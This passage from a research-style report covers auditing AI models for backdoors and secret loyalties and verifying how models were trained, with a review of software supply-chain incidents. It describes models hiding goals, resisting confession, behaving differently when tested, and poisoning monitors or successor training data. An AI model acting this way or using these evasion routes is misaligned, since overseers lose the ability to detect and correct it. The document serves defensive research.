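Two teams also scored 1.00 on large language models in 2024. One used BAIT, a method that looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence learns to connect each word of that sentence strongly to the next. BAIT tries every possible first token and checks whether the model then continues with unusual confidence, whatever the prompt.

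Those perfect scores came from only 12 test models. The triggers and responses were fixed phrases, and every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. A backdoor that often fails may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times or reach many users.

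Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security problem, despite the perfect scores. That seems right, because BAIT works by recovering a fixed phrase the attacker planted, and a secretly loyal model that chooses its own words doesn't have one.

Clean models also cause false alarms because they sometimes learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit like a backdoor. Detection is much easier if the auditor has the clean model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned and can subtract one set of weights from the other. A customer who suspects the original developer doesn't have a clean model for this comparison.

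### Auditors looking for a hidden goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. They gave it to four teams who didn't know the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that tools that break a model's internal activity into recognizable features could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. This is encouraging, but it was one model and four teams, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer.

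Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to confess. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Two others could affect a successor model. One was hiding messages in its output only when the model believed it was writing training data. The other was planting flaws in the reward functions the model wrote, which are programs that score a model during training.

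The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used a second AI model to write many different openings for the model under investigation to continue. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model.

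Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with the strongest training against confession. One tool, meant to push a model toward honesty, made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. The agent also sometimes failed to use evidence that was available, so a more capable investigator might get more from the same tools.

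Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behavior. The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest kind of model to 22.2% for the hardest. A real auditor doesn't know which kind the model being audited resembles. If it resembles the hardest kind, the audit would miss a hidden behavior almost four times out of five, so failing to find one would be very weak evidence that the model has none.

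### A loyalty that querying missed

Lamerton and Roger gave Qwen models of three sizes a narrow loyalty to one politician. The models acted on it in about 70% of test conversations that met certain conditions and almost never in others. The researchers then questioned the models in five ways, collecting 30 answers for each model, method and level of prior knowledge.

The auditor found nothing by questioning the models when told only that secret loyalties exist, or when told the conditions under which the loyalty appeared. When the auditor knew which politician the model served, the best method succeeded 17% of the time. An automated auditor that held whole conversations also couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones without knowing the politician.

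An auditor could test possible beneficiaries one at a time, but the number of conversations grows quickly. Testing 100 candidates under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. The auditor would also have to test a clean model for comparison, because clean models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of three datasets and rated how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

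| Poisoned share of the dataset | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, but their conclusion that monitoring "reliably" identifies poisoned samples is too strong. The samples would have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations on average, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them.

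It also gave that rating to two clean conversations each time, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, a dataset of 100 million documents would produce two million false alarms, while Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to install a backdoor. This kind of monitoring therefore suits a small fine-tuning dataset much better than text collected from the web.

The poisoned conversations were also obviously alarming, whereas in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, poisoned data made up of short, ordinary-looking answers got past an AI judge that knew how the attack worked. An outside auditor can read the data only if the developer shares it.

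### Models that recognize a test

Querying a model is useful only if it behaves roughly the same during the audit as it does elsewhere. Thompson's compiler turned off its attack when a user might have seen it, and a capable model could similarly hide harmful behavior whenever it detected a test.

Models now often recognize when they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study of six OpenAI models. In a safety test, their written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases, depending on the model. The range was 4.6% to 23.5% in comparable real use.

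A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a compromised model misbehaves in 90% of the tests it doesn't recognize and in none of those it does, while a clean model always passes. If the compromised model never recognizes a test, it passes 10% of the time, so a pass cuts the odds that a model is compromised by a factor of ten. If it recognizes 80% of tests, it passes with probability

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82,

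and a pass cuts the odds by only 18%. Running more tests helps little if the model recognizes all of them by the same clue.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In a test of whether they respected warnings, OpenAI's six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse than in real use. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed what was being tested, but in only 22.8% when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

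*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites other studies that disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that voicing this awareness had little effect on how open-weight models behaved in benchmarks. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being in a test.

Written reasoning may understate how often models recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognize tests more often than researchers can detect.

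Weight analysis avoids this problem because the weights stay the same no matter who examines them. Tools that read a model's internal activity avoid it only partly, because somebody has to run the model to produce that activity.

### Whether the auditor's tools can be trusted

Auditors of AI models increasingly use other AI models. In Lamerton and Roger's study, one Claude model read the training data and another judged whether conversations showed the loyalty. The judge's decisions matched the researchers' own on 45 of 50 conversations, and the five disagreements were all false alarms.

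This is a sensible check for ordinary mistakes, but it would miss a judge that works normally except when a particular phrase appears. Bowers and colleagues showed in 2026 that an attacker can put a backdoor into a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful content, while barely affecting its ordinary performance.

Monitors used after a model's release have the same weakness. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that monitoring typically uses one frontier agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. The institute's tests indicate that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Even an uncompromised monitor may therefore detect less in future.

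A compromised monitor could also meet the three successor conditions if the developer used it to screen the training data for its replacement. If the monitor only accepts or rejects documents, the attacker would also have to plant poisoned ones for every generation, whereas a monitor that writes or corrects training examples could poison them itself.

Researchers working on secret loyalties have proposed that governments get their evaluation tools from different sources than the systems they evaluate. An insider who compromised a developer's model and internal monitor would still have to get past a monitor made elsewhere. Wheeler's second compiler works on the same principle.

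Models from different suppliers may still not be independent, because both companies may have fine-tuned the same open-weight model or trained on the same public text. One set of planted web pages could then, in principle, put the same backdoor into both the suspect model and its monitor, even if the two differed greatly in size.

It helps if the monitor is older than the suspect model, as with Wheeler's second compiler, because an older monitor can't have learned from the suspect model's output. But the suspect model may have learned from the monitor's output, in which case the two could share a flaw. An old monitor may also be too weak to understand what a newer model is doing.

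Auditors can test their tools on models with known hidden behaviors, such as the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues released. These tests would expose a tool that misses most hidden behaviors, but not one that misses only a backdoor planted by the tool's maker.

### Comparing code from several models

McDanel proposes a way to use several models without having to decide which of them is trustworthy. Each model writes a program for the same request, and the other models calculate how likely they would have been to write it. For a program c of N tokens, model M's rating is

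L(c, M) = (1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens).

For each program, the user averages the ratings from every model except the one that wrote it, then picks the program with the highest average. If one model inserts malicious code, the others should assign that code a low probability and rate the program lower.

McDanel states the assumptions that the models come from origins different enough that they don't share a hidden vulnerability, and that the malicious part is fairly large compared with the whole program. He reports no experiment.

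The second assumption rules out many of the most important attacks. Suppose a backdoor adds five tokens, each about 150 times less likely than the code around it, so that the natural logarithm of each token's probability is about 5 lower. In a program of 20 tokens, the rating falls by 5 × 5/20, or 1.25. In a program of 2,000 tokens, it falls by 0.0125, which is probably too small to distinguish from the normal differences between two programs without backdoors.

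Other models may assign a high probability to malicious code, because public code contains many security flaws. An attack can also leave something out, as when Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents omitted a security check. McDanel's method might still catch large, unusual insertions, but it would be unwise to rely on it for code where a single missing check could be disastrous.

### When agreement is evidence

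A match in Wheeler's test is convincing because the clean source has only one correct result. Two uncompromised AI models asked for the same program will usually write different code, so a difference in their code isn't a sign of tampering. Similar code may mean only that the models were trained on the same examples.

How much agreement is worth depends on how often two tools fail together. If each misses a flaw with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both miss it with probability

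p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two audits each miss 5% of flaws and their failures are independent, both miss the same flaw about one time in 400. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it about one time in 38. Knight and Leveson found that even programs people wrote separately tend to fail on the same inputs, and AI models often have much more in common than those programmers did.

Tests suggest that using a variety of auditing tools still helps. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from a single team, although the gain was less dependable on another set of held-out models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent with ordinary chat noticed a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, while an agent that also had summaries from an automated auditor noticed it in only 37. But the second agent was better at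 recognizing a model that agreed with users when they were wrong. It did so in 41 investigations, compared with 17 for the first agent.

These results show that different auditing methods can make different mistakes. McDanel's method depends on how often two code-writing models make the same security mistake, which these results don't measure.

Developers could get closer to Wheeler's test by comparing the programs' outputs instead of their code. If a specification allows only one correct output for an input and two programs give different outputs, at least one is wrong, and a person can investigate that input. This comparison would miss a backdoor if none of the inputs triggered it, or if both programs contained it.

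## Methods for verifying how a model was trained and what is running

Auditors of a finished model often don't know what to look for, but they could instead check the developer's account of how it trained the model. The most direct check is to rerun the training code on the same data and see whether it produces the same weights. A match would link the weights to code and data that people can read, as a reproducible build links a program to its source code.

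### Why two honest runs differ

Two honest runs of the same training process usually end with different weights, partly because the order of additions affects rounding. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe several other causes they had to remove before outsiders could replay their language model's training. Some chips calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed gives different random numbers on different chips. Ordinary data-loading software also changes the order of the training examples when the number of chips changes.

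Even a fixed order of additions isn't enough across chips, because manufacturers round intermediate results differently. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with four terms:

65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001.

The answer should be 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns about 0.002, but an NVIDIA L40S returns 0. Over thousands of training steps, such differences can produce visibly different models.

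Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn dealt with each cause by imposing one convention everywhere. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order and treats tiny numbers as Apple's chips do. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position in the sequence, so the number doesn't depend on which chip uses it. The order of the training data depends only on the seed and the lists of files.

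### What identical results cost

How much exact repeatability slows training depends mainly on what must be allowed to change between the two runs. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Megatron Core software can repeat a run exactly on the same arrangement of NVIDIA chips in about 2% more time. Other software slows down more. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode can lower training throughput by up to 37.9%, and offers a faster way to do one of the computationally heavy calculations.

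Rhyner and colleagues designed CertiSum to produce identical results on chips from different manufacturers. It calculates sums exactly and rounds only at the end, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result. This is practical because they train with 4-bit numbers, whose sums usually fit within the 24 bits of precision that the chips already provide. CertiSum checks whether each sum was certain to fit and recalculates it if not.

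| System | What can change without changing the result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Only the time of the run | 2% more time |
| CertiSum | The number of chips, and AMD or NVIDIA as the manufacturer | 11.8% to 60.5% more time per step on larger inputs |
| OPEN-1B | The type of hardware, including NVIDIA chips, ordinary processors and Apple chips | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower |
| Batch-invariant inference | The number of other requests the model handles at the same time | 61.5% lower throughput at first, later about 34% |

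The last row covers running a finished model, with figures from *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The rows use different baselines, so they are only a rough guide, but they make it hard to argue that exact repetition is impossible for large models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as deterministic end to end.

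Developers also have a commercial reason to pay for this. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's answers and another updates its weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that these programs can calculate noticeably different probabilities for the same answer, which interferes with learning. Software that removes the mismatch also makes the work easier to audit.

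### Different chips, but the same software

In the strongest comparison across hardware so far, Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on AMD chips and again on NVIDIA chips. Every loss and the final weights matched bit for bit. With the manufacturers' ordinary software, the losses differed from the first step onward, by as much as 20%.

The match is evidence against tampering in either manufacturer's chips or low-level tools, at least for those 200 steps. But both runs used CertiSum, so a backdoor in its code could have altered them in the same way, and the comparison would not have shown it.

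OPEN-1B has the same weakness. Anyone can replay one of its training steps on a home computer and compare the result with a published hash, a short digital fingerprint of the data. But the trainer and the auditor both use RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library of mathematical operations. If RepOps added a backdoor during training, the auditor's copy would add it too, and the hashes would match. Similarly, a compiler with Thompson's backdoor would add the backdoor again when used to rebuild itself.

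Bit-for-bit comparison tends to lead everyone to use the same library, because another library would have to copy all its conventions to produce the same bits. Exact sums could help, because each has only one correct answer. A second team could write its own version of CertiSum from the specification and compare results, which would be close to diverse double-compiling. None of these experiments included such a comparison for a whole training run.

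Independent software exists for smaller calculations. Badash and colleagues wrote a program that reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, and its results exactly matched those of three generations of chips in every test. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced a complete pass through a language model with 4 billion parameters.

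Cankaya also found that ordinary software for running models is already deterministic, except for a few operations that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. An auditor needs to know the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, how the chips divide the work, and how many requests the model processed together. Only the number of requests normally changes while the model is running, so the provider only has to record one extra whole number per pass.

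Comparing intermediate numbers could expose some attacks that comparing final answers would miss. For example, Warnecke and colleagues' malicious chip replaces weights, which should change some of the intermediate numbers even on inputs without the trigger. The comparison would still miss a malicious program that, like ImpNet's detector, does nothing until the trigger appears.

The emulators aren't fully independent of the chips either. Both teams worked out how the chips behave by testing them, and Cankaya's program includes a 4-gigabyte table of one chip function's outputs for every possible 32-bit input. If a manufacturer had tampered with that function in every chip, the table would contain the tampered outputs.

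### What a successful replay leaves open

A perfect replay shows that the published recipe produces the published weights. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't remove biases, and it doesn't remove poison from the data either. It does rule out undisclosed data, so an auditor can search a complete dataset, although poison like that of Draganov and colleagues might survive the search.

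It is also unclear who would replay all the training steps. OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion parameters and trained for about 28 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 chips. Its reported speed implies roughly 85,000 steps. A single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay one step and more than two years to replay them all.

Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to check one step each. The auditors would have to coordinate, because if 85,000 people each picked a step at random, many would pick the same ones and about 37% of the steps would remain unchecked.

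### Proofs made from checkpoints

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced an earlier method that accepts approximate matches and checks only part of the training. In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves the weights every k steps as checkpoints, along with a record of the data and settings used. A verifier starts from one checkpoint W, repeats the next k steps and gets W′. The verifier accepts the segment if the distance between W′ and the trainer's next checkpoint is at most a tolerance δ, which allows for rounding differences.

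Jia and colleagues wanted to help developers prove that they had trained a model rather than stolen it. They argued that faking the checkpoints would take at least as much computing as honest training. To save computing, their verifier repeats only the segments of training in which the weights changed most, since a forger who skips work is likely to leave large jumps between checkpoints.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that neither shortcut is safe. A forger can make false checkpoints whose errors stay within the tolerance, with a fraction of the computation that training takes. A forger who knows how the verifier chooses segments can also steer the verifier toward segments that were honestly trained. Several of the original designers worked on the paper, which concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without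 a better understanding of how training behaves.

A tolerance is risky because small deviations can add up across segments. Suppose there are 1,000 segments and each check allows an error of size δ. Ordinary rounding errors of that size point in random directions and partly cancel, so they add up to about √1,000 × δ, or 32δ. Someone who pushes the weights the same way in every segment can move them by 1,000δ and still pass every check. This rough estimate ignores how later training changes the errors. Exact comparison avoids the problem by setting δ to zero.

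Models often start from weights that somebody else trained. Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for those weights, and another for any model before that, in what they call a chain of trust. This would help find a backdoor that came with a downloaded model. However, the chain follows only weights, so a new model that starts from random numbers has no earlier link, even if an older model wrote all of its training data.

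For a new model, the verifier checks that the starting weights look like random draws from the claimed distribution. This statistical test can catch a trainer who starts from a stolen model, but it would not catch Goldwasser and colleagues' random-number backdoor.

### Why spot checks miss small changes

Suppose a verifier can repeat any segment exactly and picks segments at random, so the trainer can't steer the choice. If the training has N segments and the trainer altered m of them, the chance that n checks find at least one is approximately

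1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ.

If the trainer altered one of a training run's 10,000 segments, a verifier who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the verifier would have to check 9,500. If the trainer altered 300 segments, 100 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Spot checks are therefore good at catching a company that skips much of the training to save money, but they could easily miss a backdoor like Souly and colleagues', which needed only 250 documents. Even if each document fell in a different step of an 85,000-step run, 100 random checks would find one only about a quarter of the time. One step of OPEN-1B processes about 4.7 million tokens, so in principle all 250 documents could fit into one step, and 100 random checks would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

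Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to check the data while repeating less of the training. Their method, proof-of-training-data, relies on a model's temporary improvement on examples it has just seen. The verifier tests a checkpoint on the examples that the trainer claims to have used most recently, and is suspicious if the model shows no such improvement. The trainer must also commit to a random seed in advance, so it has less freedom to arrange the random numbers afterwards.

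The method from Choi and colleagues caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning that they knew of. It gives evidence that a model was trained on the declared data, but much weaker evidence that it was trained on nothing else. Donaghy and colleagues object that a few undeclared examples could add a backdoor without the test detecting them.

Neither method would expose a tampered framework that the trainer and verifier share.

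### Settling a disagreement with one small calculation

A customer without enough computing power to repeat a training run could pay two companies to do it separately. If their final weights differ, at least one company is wrong, and the customer needs a way to find out which that takes little computing power. Canetti and colleagues developed this approach, called refereed delegation, for ordinary programs, and *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI training.

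Suppose the companies start from the same weights but disagree about the weights after 1,048,576 training steps. The referee asks each for a hash of its weights at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half of the steps; otherwise, it is in the first half. The referee repeats this check on the half that contains the difference. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, 20 halvings are enough to find the first step on which the companies disagree. They agree about the weights before that step, so the referee only has to determine what that step should have produced.

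Arun and colleagues' system, Verde, finds the disputed step in fewer rounds because the referee requests a batch of hashes each time. With 20 hashes per round, five rounds are enough for 1,048,576 steps, and each company repeats less than 6% of the training to supply the missing hashes. The referee then looks within that step for the first operation whose inputs or result the companies disagree about. This may be a single matrix multiplication, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

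If at least one company is honest and everyone's software gives identical results, the referee will accept the correct weights. This is a much stronger guarantee than a majority vote provides, because it holds however many of the other companies are dishonest. Altering only a single step doesn't help a dishonest company, because the change makes the final hashes differ and the search then finds that step.

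The referee steps in only when the companies disagree, so two companies that make the same error will pass. Arun and colleagues warn about "related faults", for instance when both companies rent the same data center. A tampered library is another related fault if both companies use it, and Verde makes that more likely because both use the RepOps library to get identical results.

If the companies used independently written tools that followed the same arithmetic rules, Verde could be an excellent test for trusting-trust attacks. A mismatch in Wheeler's test shows only that something differs, but Verde would trace the difference to one operation. The referee would also need an independent tool, because a referee with the tampered library would side with the wrong company. Since the referee checks only one operation, it could use a slow program on an ordinary processor, like the one Badash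 and colleagues wrote.

The main practical obstacle is the cost of training the model twice with slower software. Training a model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100 chip and 374% longer on an older T4. Few organizations could repeat the training of a frontier model, and the developer would have to give one of them its data and code. Refereed delegation is more realistic for fine-tuning or for checking a disputed part of a longer run.

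### Proofs that need no repeat

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that it performed a calculation correctly without showing them the data or the weights. The trainer turns the calculation into a very large set of equations that all hold exactly when the training step is correct. It then publishes a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. Others can check an honest proof quickly, and it should be infeasible to find a convincing proof for false results.

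To prove a whole training run, the trainer must prove each step and show that it starts with the weights the previous step produced. Spot checks are unnecessary because the trainer couldn't produce a valid proof for an altered step, even if it were only one in 10,000. The verifier also doesn't have to trust the trainer's chips, framework or staff, since a chip that calculated the wrong weights couldn't produce a valid proof for them.

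Arun and colleagues estimated that making such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. They cite two systems from 2024. One took over a minute to prove a single pass through a network with 125 million parameters, and the other took about 15 minutes to prove one training step. At the 10,000-fold ratio, proving OPEN-1B's 28 days of training would take about 760 years on the same hardware. Cankaya, writing in 2026, notes significant progress on proofs for running language models, but the 2024 systems are far too slow for a frontier training run.

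The verifier still has to trust the equations, just as someone checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to trust its definitions. The program that turns the training code into equations is a kind of compiler. If somebody tampered with it, the equations could describe training with a backdoor, and an honest trainer would then prove that it had carried out that training. The verifier could detect this only by reading the equations or regenerating them with an independent tool. The program that checks the proofs must also be sound, as Lean's kernel must.

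The equations can include fixed inputs, such as a dataset's published hash or random numbers the customer supplies, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggested. As with a replay, the dataset could still be poisoned.

### Signatures and records of origin

Most developers can use a much simpler protection, which is to sign a hash of the model's weights so that users can check that the weights haven't changed since. This stops an attacker who swaps the file on a download site, unless the attacker has stolen the signing key. The signature doesn't show how the developer made the file. For example, if Bell Labs had signed Thompson's altered compiler, the signature would have been valid.

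Provenance records describe the steps before the signature. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets requirements for how software projects record their builds. At its higher levels, a separate build service writes and signs the record, so a developer can't simply invent one. Another framework, in-toto, has each person or machine in the process sign a statement listing the hashes of the files they received and produced. A user can compare these hashes to check that nobody replaced a file between one step and the next.

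An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the datasets, earlier models and software used to make a model. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software inventories, have fields for models and datasets. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of the data a developer used and where it came from, and logs that nobody can secretly change.

A log of this kind prevents people from rewriting an entry later, but the entry may have been false from the start. If an AI agent writes both the training data and the record of it, the record's accuracy depends on the agent's honesty. A developer can reduce this risk by having the storage and training systems record hashes automatically.

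Accurate records also don't expose a tampered tool that everybody trusts. If a build used an altered copy of `strip`, the record would contain that copy's hash, which would match the hash in everyone else's records. The record becomes useful after somebody discovers the tampering by other means. A developer could then find and replace every model built with that copy, which Thompson's victims had no way to do. For AI, the record should also list the models that wrote data, graded answers or approved code.

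### Evidence from the chip

Attestation is meant to show that a server is running a particular file, which the presence of a signed copy on the server doesn't show. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the processor. When a protected program starts, the processor calculates the program's hash and signs it, along with a random number the customer has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old signed response. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the expected one.

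If everything works, the customer knows that a genuine processor loaded a particular program. The program can then report the hash of the model it is serving. The customer has to trust the processor's design, the manufacturer's handling of keys, and the program itself.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines attestation with repeated training. Its system, AFTUNE, lets a customer check a company's fine-tuning of a private model. The customer repeats selected blocks of the work inside a protected part of a machine and compares the results with hashes and values that the company recorded. AFTUNE works with ordinary software because it allows for small numerical differences, so it must set a tolerance, as proof-of-learning did.

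In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on this kind of hardware: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The processors encrypted protected programs' memory, but they always produced the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address, so the researchers could recognize or replay data without breaking the encryption. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the other two attacks cost less than $1,000.

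WireTap and TEE.fail recovered the secret keys that processors use for attestation. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement that a machine is running approved software. TEE.fail also showed that stolen processor keys could undermine NVIDIA's protection for AI chips, which relies on the processor beside them. Intel and AMD replied that their technology was never meant to stop attackers with physical access.

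That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers or other customers, but it is serious for anyone checking an AI company's claims about its own data center, because the company has physical access to every machine. Inspectors could seal or watch the machines, but they would then be relying on the seals as well as the signatures.

Attestation doesn't address Thompson's attack. If the customer computes the expected hash by building the program from clean source with the same tampered compiler as the provider, both will get the same hash and the check will succeed.

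### How the methods compare

| Method | What a pass shows | What users must trust | Can a tampered tool shared by both sides go unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat of training | The stated recipe gives these weights | The recipe, the data and the tools used for both runs | Yes, unless the second run uses independent tools |
| Checkpoint proofs | The checked segments are approximately right | The tolerance, the choice of segments and the verifier's tools | Yes |
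| Refereed recomputation | The result is correct if at least one party is honest | One party, the referee and their tools | Yes, because there is no disagreement to settle |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The trainer's results satisfy the stated equations | The cryptography, the equations and the proof checker | Not in the trainer's chips or framework, but yes in the tool that writes the equations |
| Signature | The file hasn't changed since the key holder signed it | The key holder and the security of the key | Yes |
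| Provenance records | The recorded steps fit together | Whoever or whatever wrote the records | Yes, but the records help with the cleanup afterwards |
| Attestation | A genuine processor loaded a program with this hash | The manufacturer, the key and the physical security of the machine | Yes |

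## What real supply-chain incidents show

Attackers have tampered with build tools several times, in some cases without changing the victims' source code. The closest parallel to Thompson's compiler is the Induc virus, which antivirus companies identified in August 2009.

### Tampered build tools from 2009 to 2024

The Induc virus spread through Delphi, a tool for writing Windows programs. When someone ran an infected program on a computer with Delphi installed, the virus replaced one of Delphi's precompiled library files with an altered copy. Delphi then put the virus into every program built on that computer, even though the programmer's own source code was clean. Induc did nothing except spread, and it had probably circulated for months before anyone noticed. It also infected some programs for stealing bank details, presumably without their programmers knowing.

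Developers trusted the altered library, and each copy infected more programs, so Induc came close to meeting the successor conditions. It did not meet the second, because it modified libraries that were already installed rather than newly built replacements. Delphi's users rarely rebuilt that library, so the virus, unlike the backdoor in Thompson's compiler, didn't have to survive a rebuild.

XcodeGhost (2015) was a tampered version of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps. Many developers in China had downloaded Xcode from file-sharing sites because Apple's servers were slow there. The tampered copies added code to each app that collected information about the phone and sent it to the attackers. Infected apps, including a version of the messaging app WeChat, passed Apple's review. Chinese developers reported the problem, and security researchers traced the code to Xcode. The attack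 fails the second condition because Apple builds each new Xcode without using the tampered copies. A developer could remove the added code from an app by downloading Xcode from Apple and rebuilding the app.

The attackers who broke into SolarWinds put a program on the server that built Orion, the company's network-management software. Whenever the server compiled Orion, the program swapped in an altered source file and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The security company FireEye, one of those customers, discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. As at Bell Labs, reading the stored source would not have revealed the backdoor. Unlike a compiler, though, Orion isn't used to build its own next version, so the attackers could alter new versions only while their program stayed on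 the server.

The XZ Utils backdoor took more patience. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to this compression tool for more than two years, became a maintainer, and released two backdoored versions in early 2024. The script that activated the backdoor was in the release archives but not in the public code repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor that March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions. Developers use XZ to unpack source code, so a tampered copy could conceivably alter the source of the next XZ. Investigators found no such behavior in this backdoor, which targeted the remote-login program, so it doesn't meet the second condition either.

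### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Most of the 2026 attackers used a simpler method. They stole developers' publishing credentials and released malicious versions of the software under the developers' names.

One campaign began with Trivy, a free program that scans software for known security flaws. According to its maker, Aqua Security (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automation on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in late February and stole a privileged access token, which works like a password for programs. Aqua disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced credentials, but the attackers published a malicious Trivy release on March 19. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that the attackers used a token stolen three weeks earlier, so Aqua must have missed at least one. The attackers also redirected 76 of the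 77 version labels of the component that other projects use to run Trivy automatically.

Aqua's commercial products run on a separate platform. In a statement quoted by TechNadu (2026), the company said the malicious release never entered that platform.

LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, used Trivy to improve its security. It is downloaded more than 95 million times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). On March 24, the attackers used publishing credentials obtained through Trivy to release two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses in the release process. It always fetched the latest Trivy instead of a fixed version, kept long-lived publishing credentials where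 any program in the process could read them, and ran every step in one shared environment.

The attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the public source code was clean and that customers using the official Docker image (a ready-to-run package of the software) were unaffected, because the image was set to use specific versions of its components. But many AI agent frameworks install LiteLLM automatically, so people could receive the malicious version without choosing to install LiteLLM.

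The malware was noticed because a flaw in it started runaway processes that crashed a computer (Halborn, 2026). Thompson's compiler similarly attracted attention at Bell Labs because a bug made it grow each time it compiled itself.

Three days later, malicious versions of Telnyx, a library for a voice-agent service, appeared on PyPI. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026) quotes an Endor Labs researcher who thought the attackers had most likely found the Telnyx publishing token among the secrets stolen through LiteLLM. The timing and the reused encryption key support a link, but nobody has shown exactly where the token came from.

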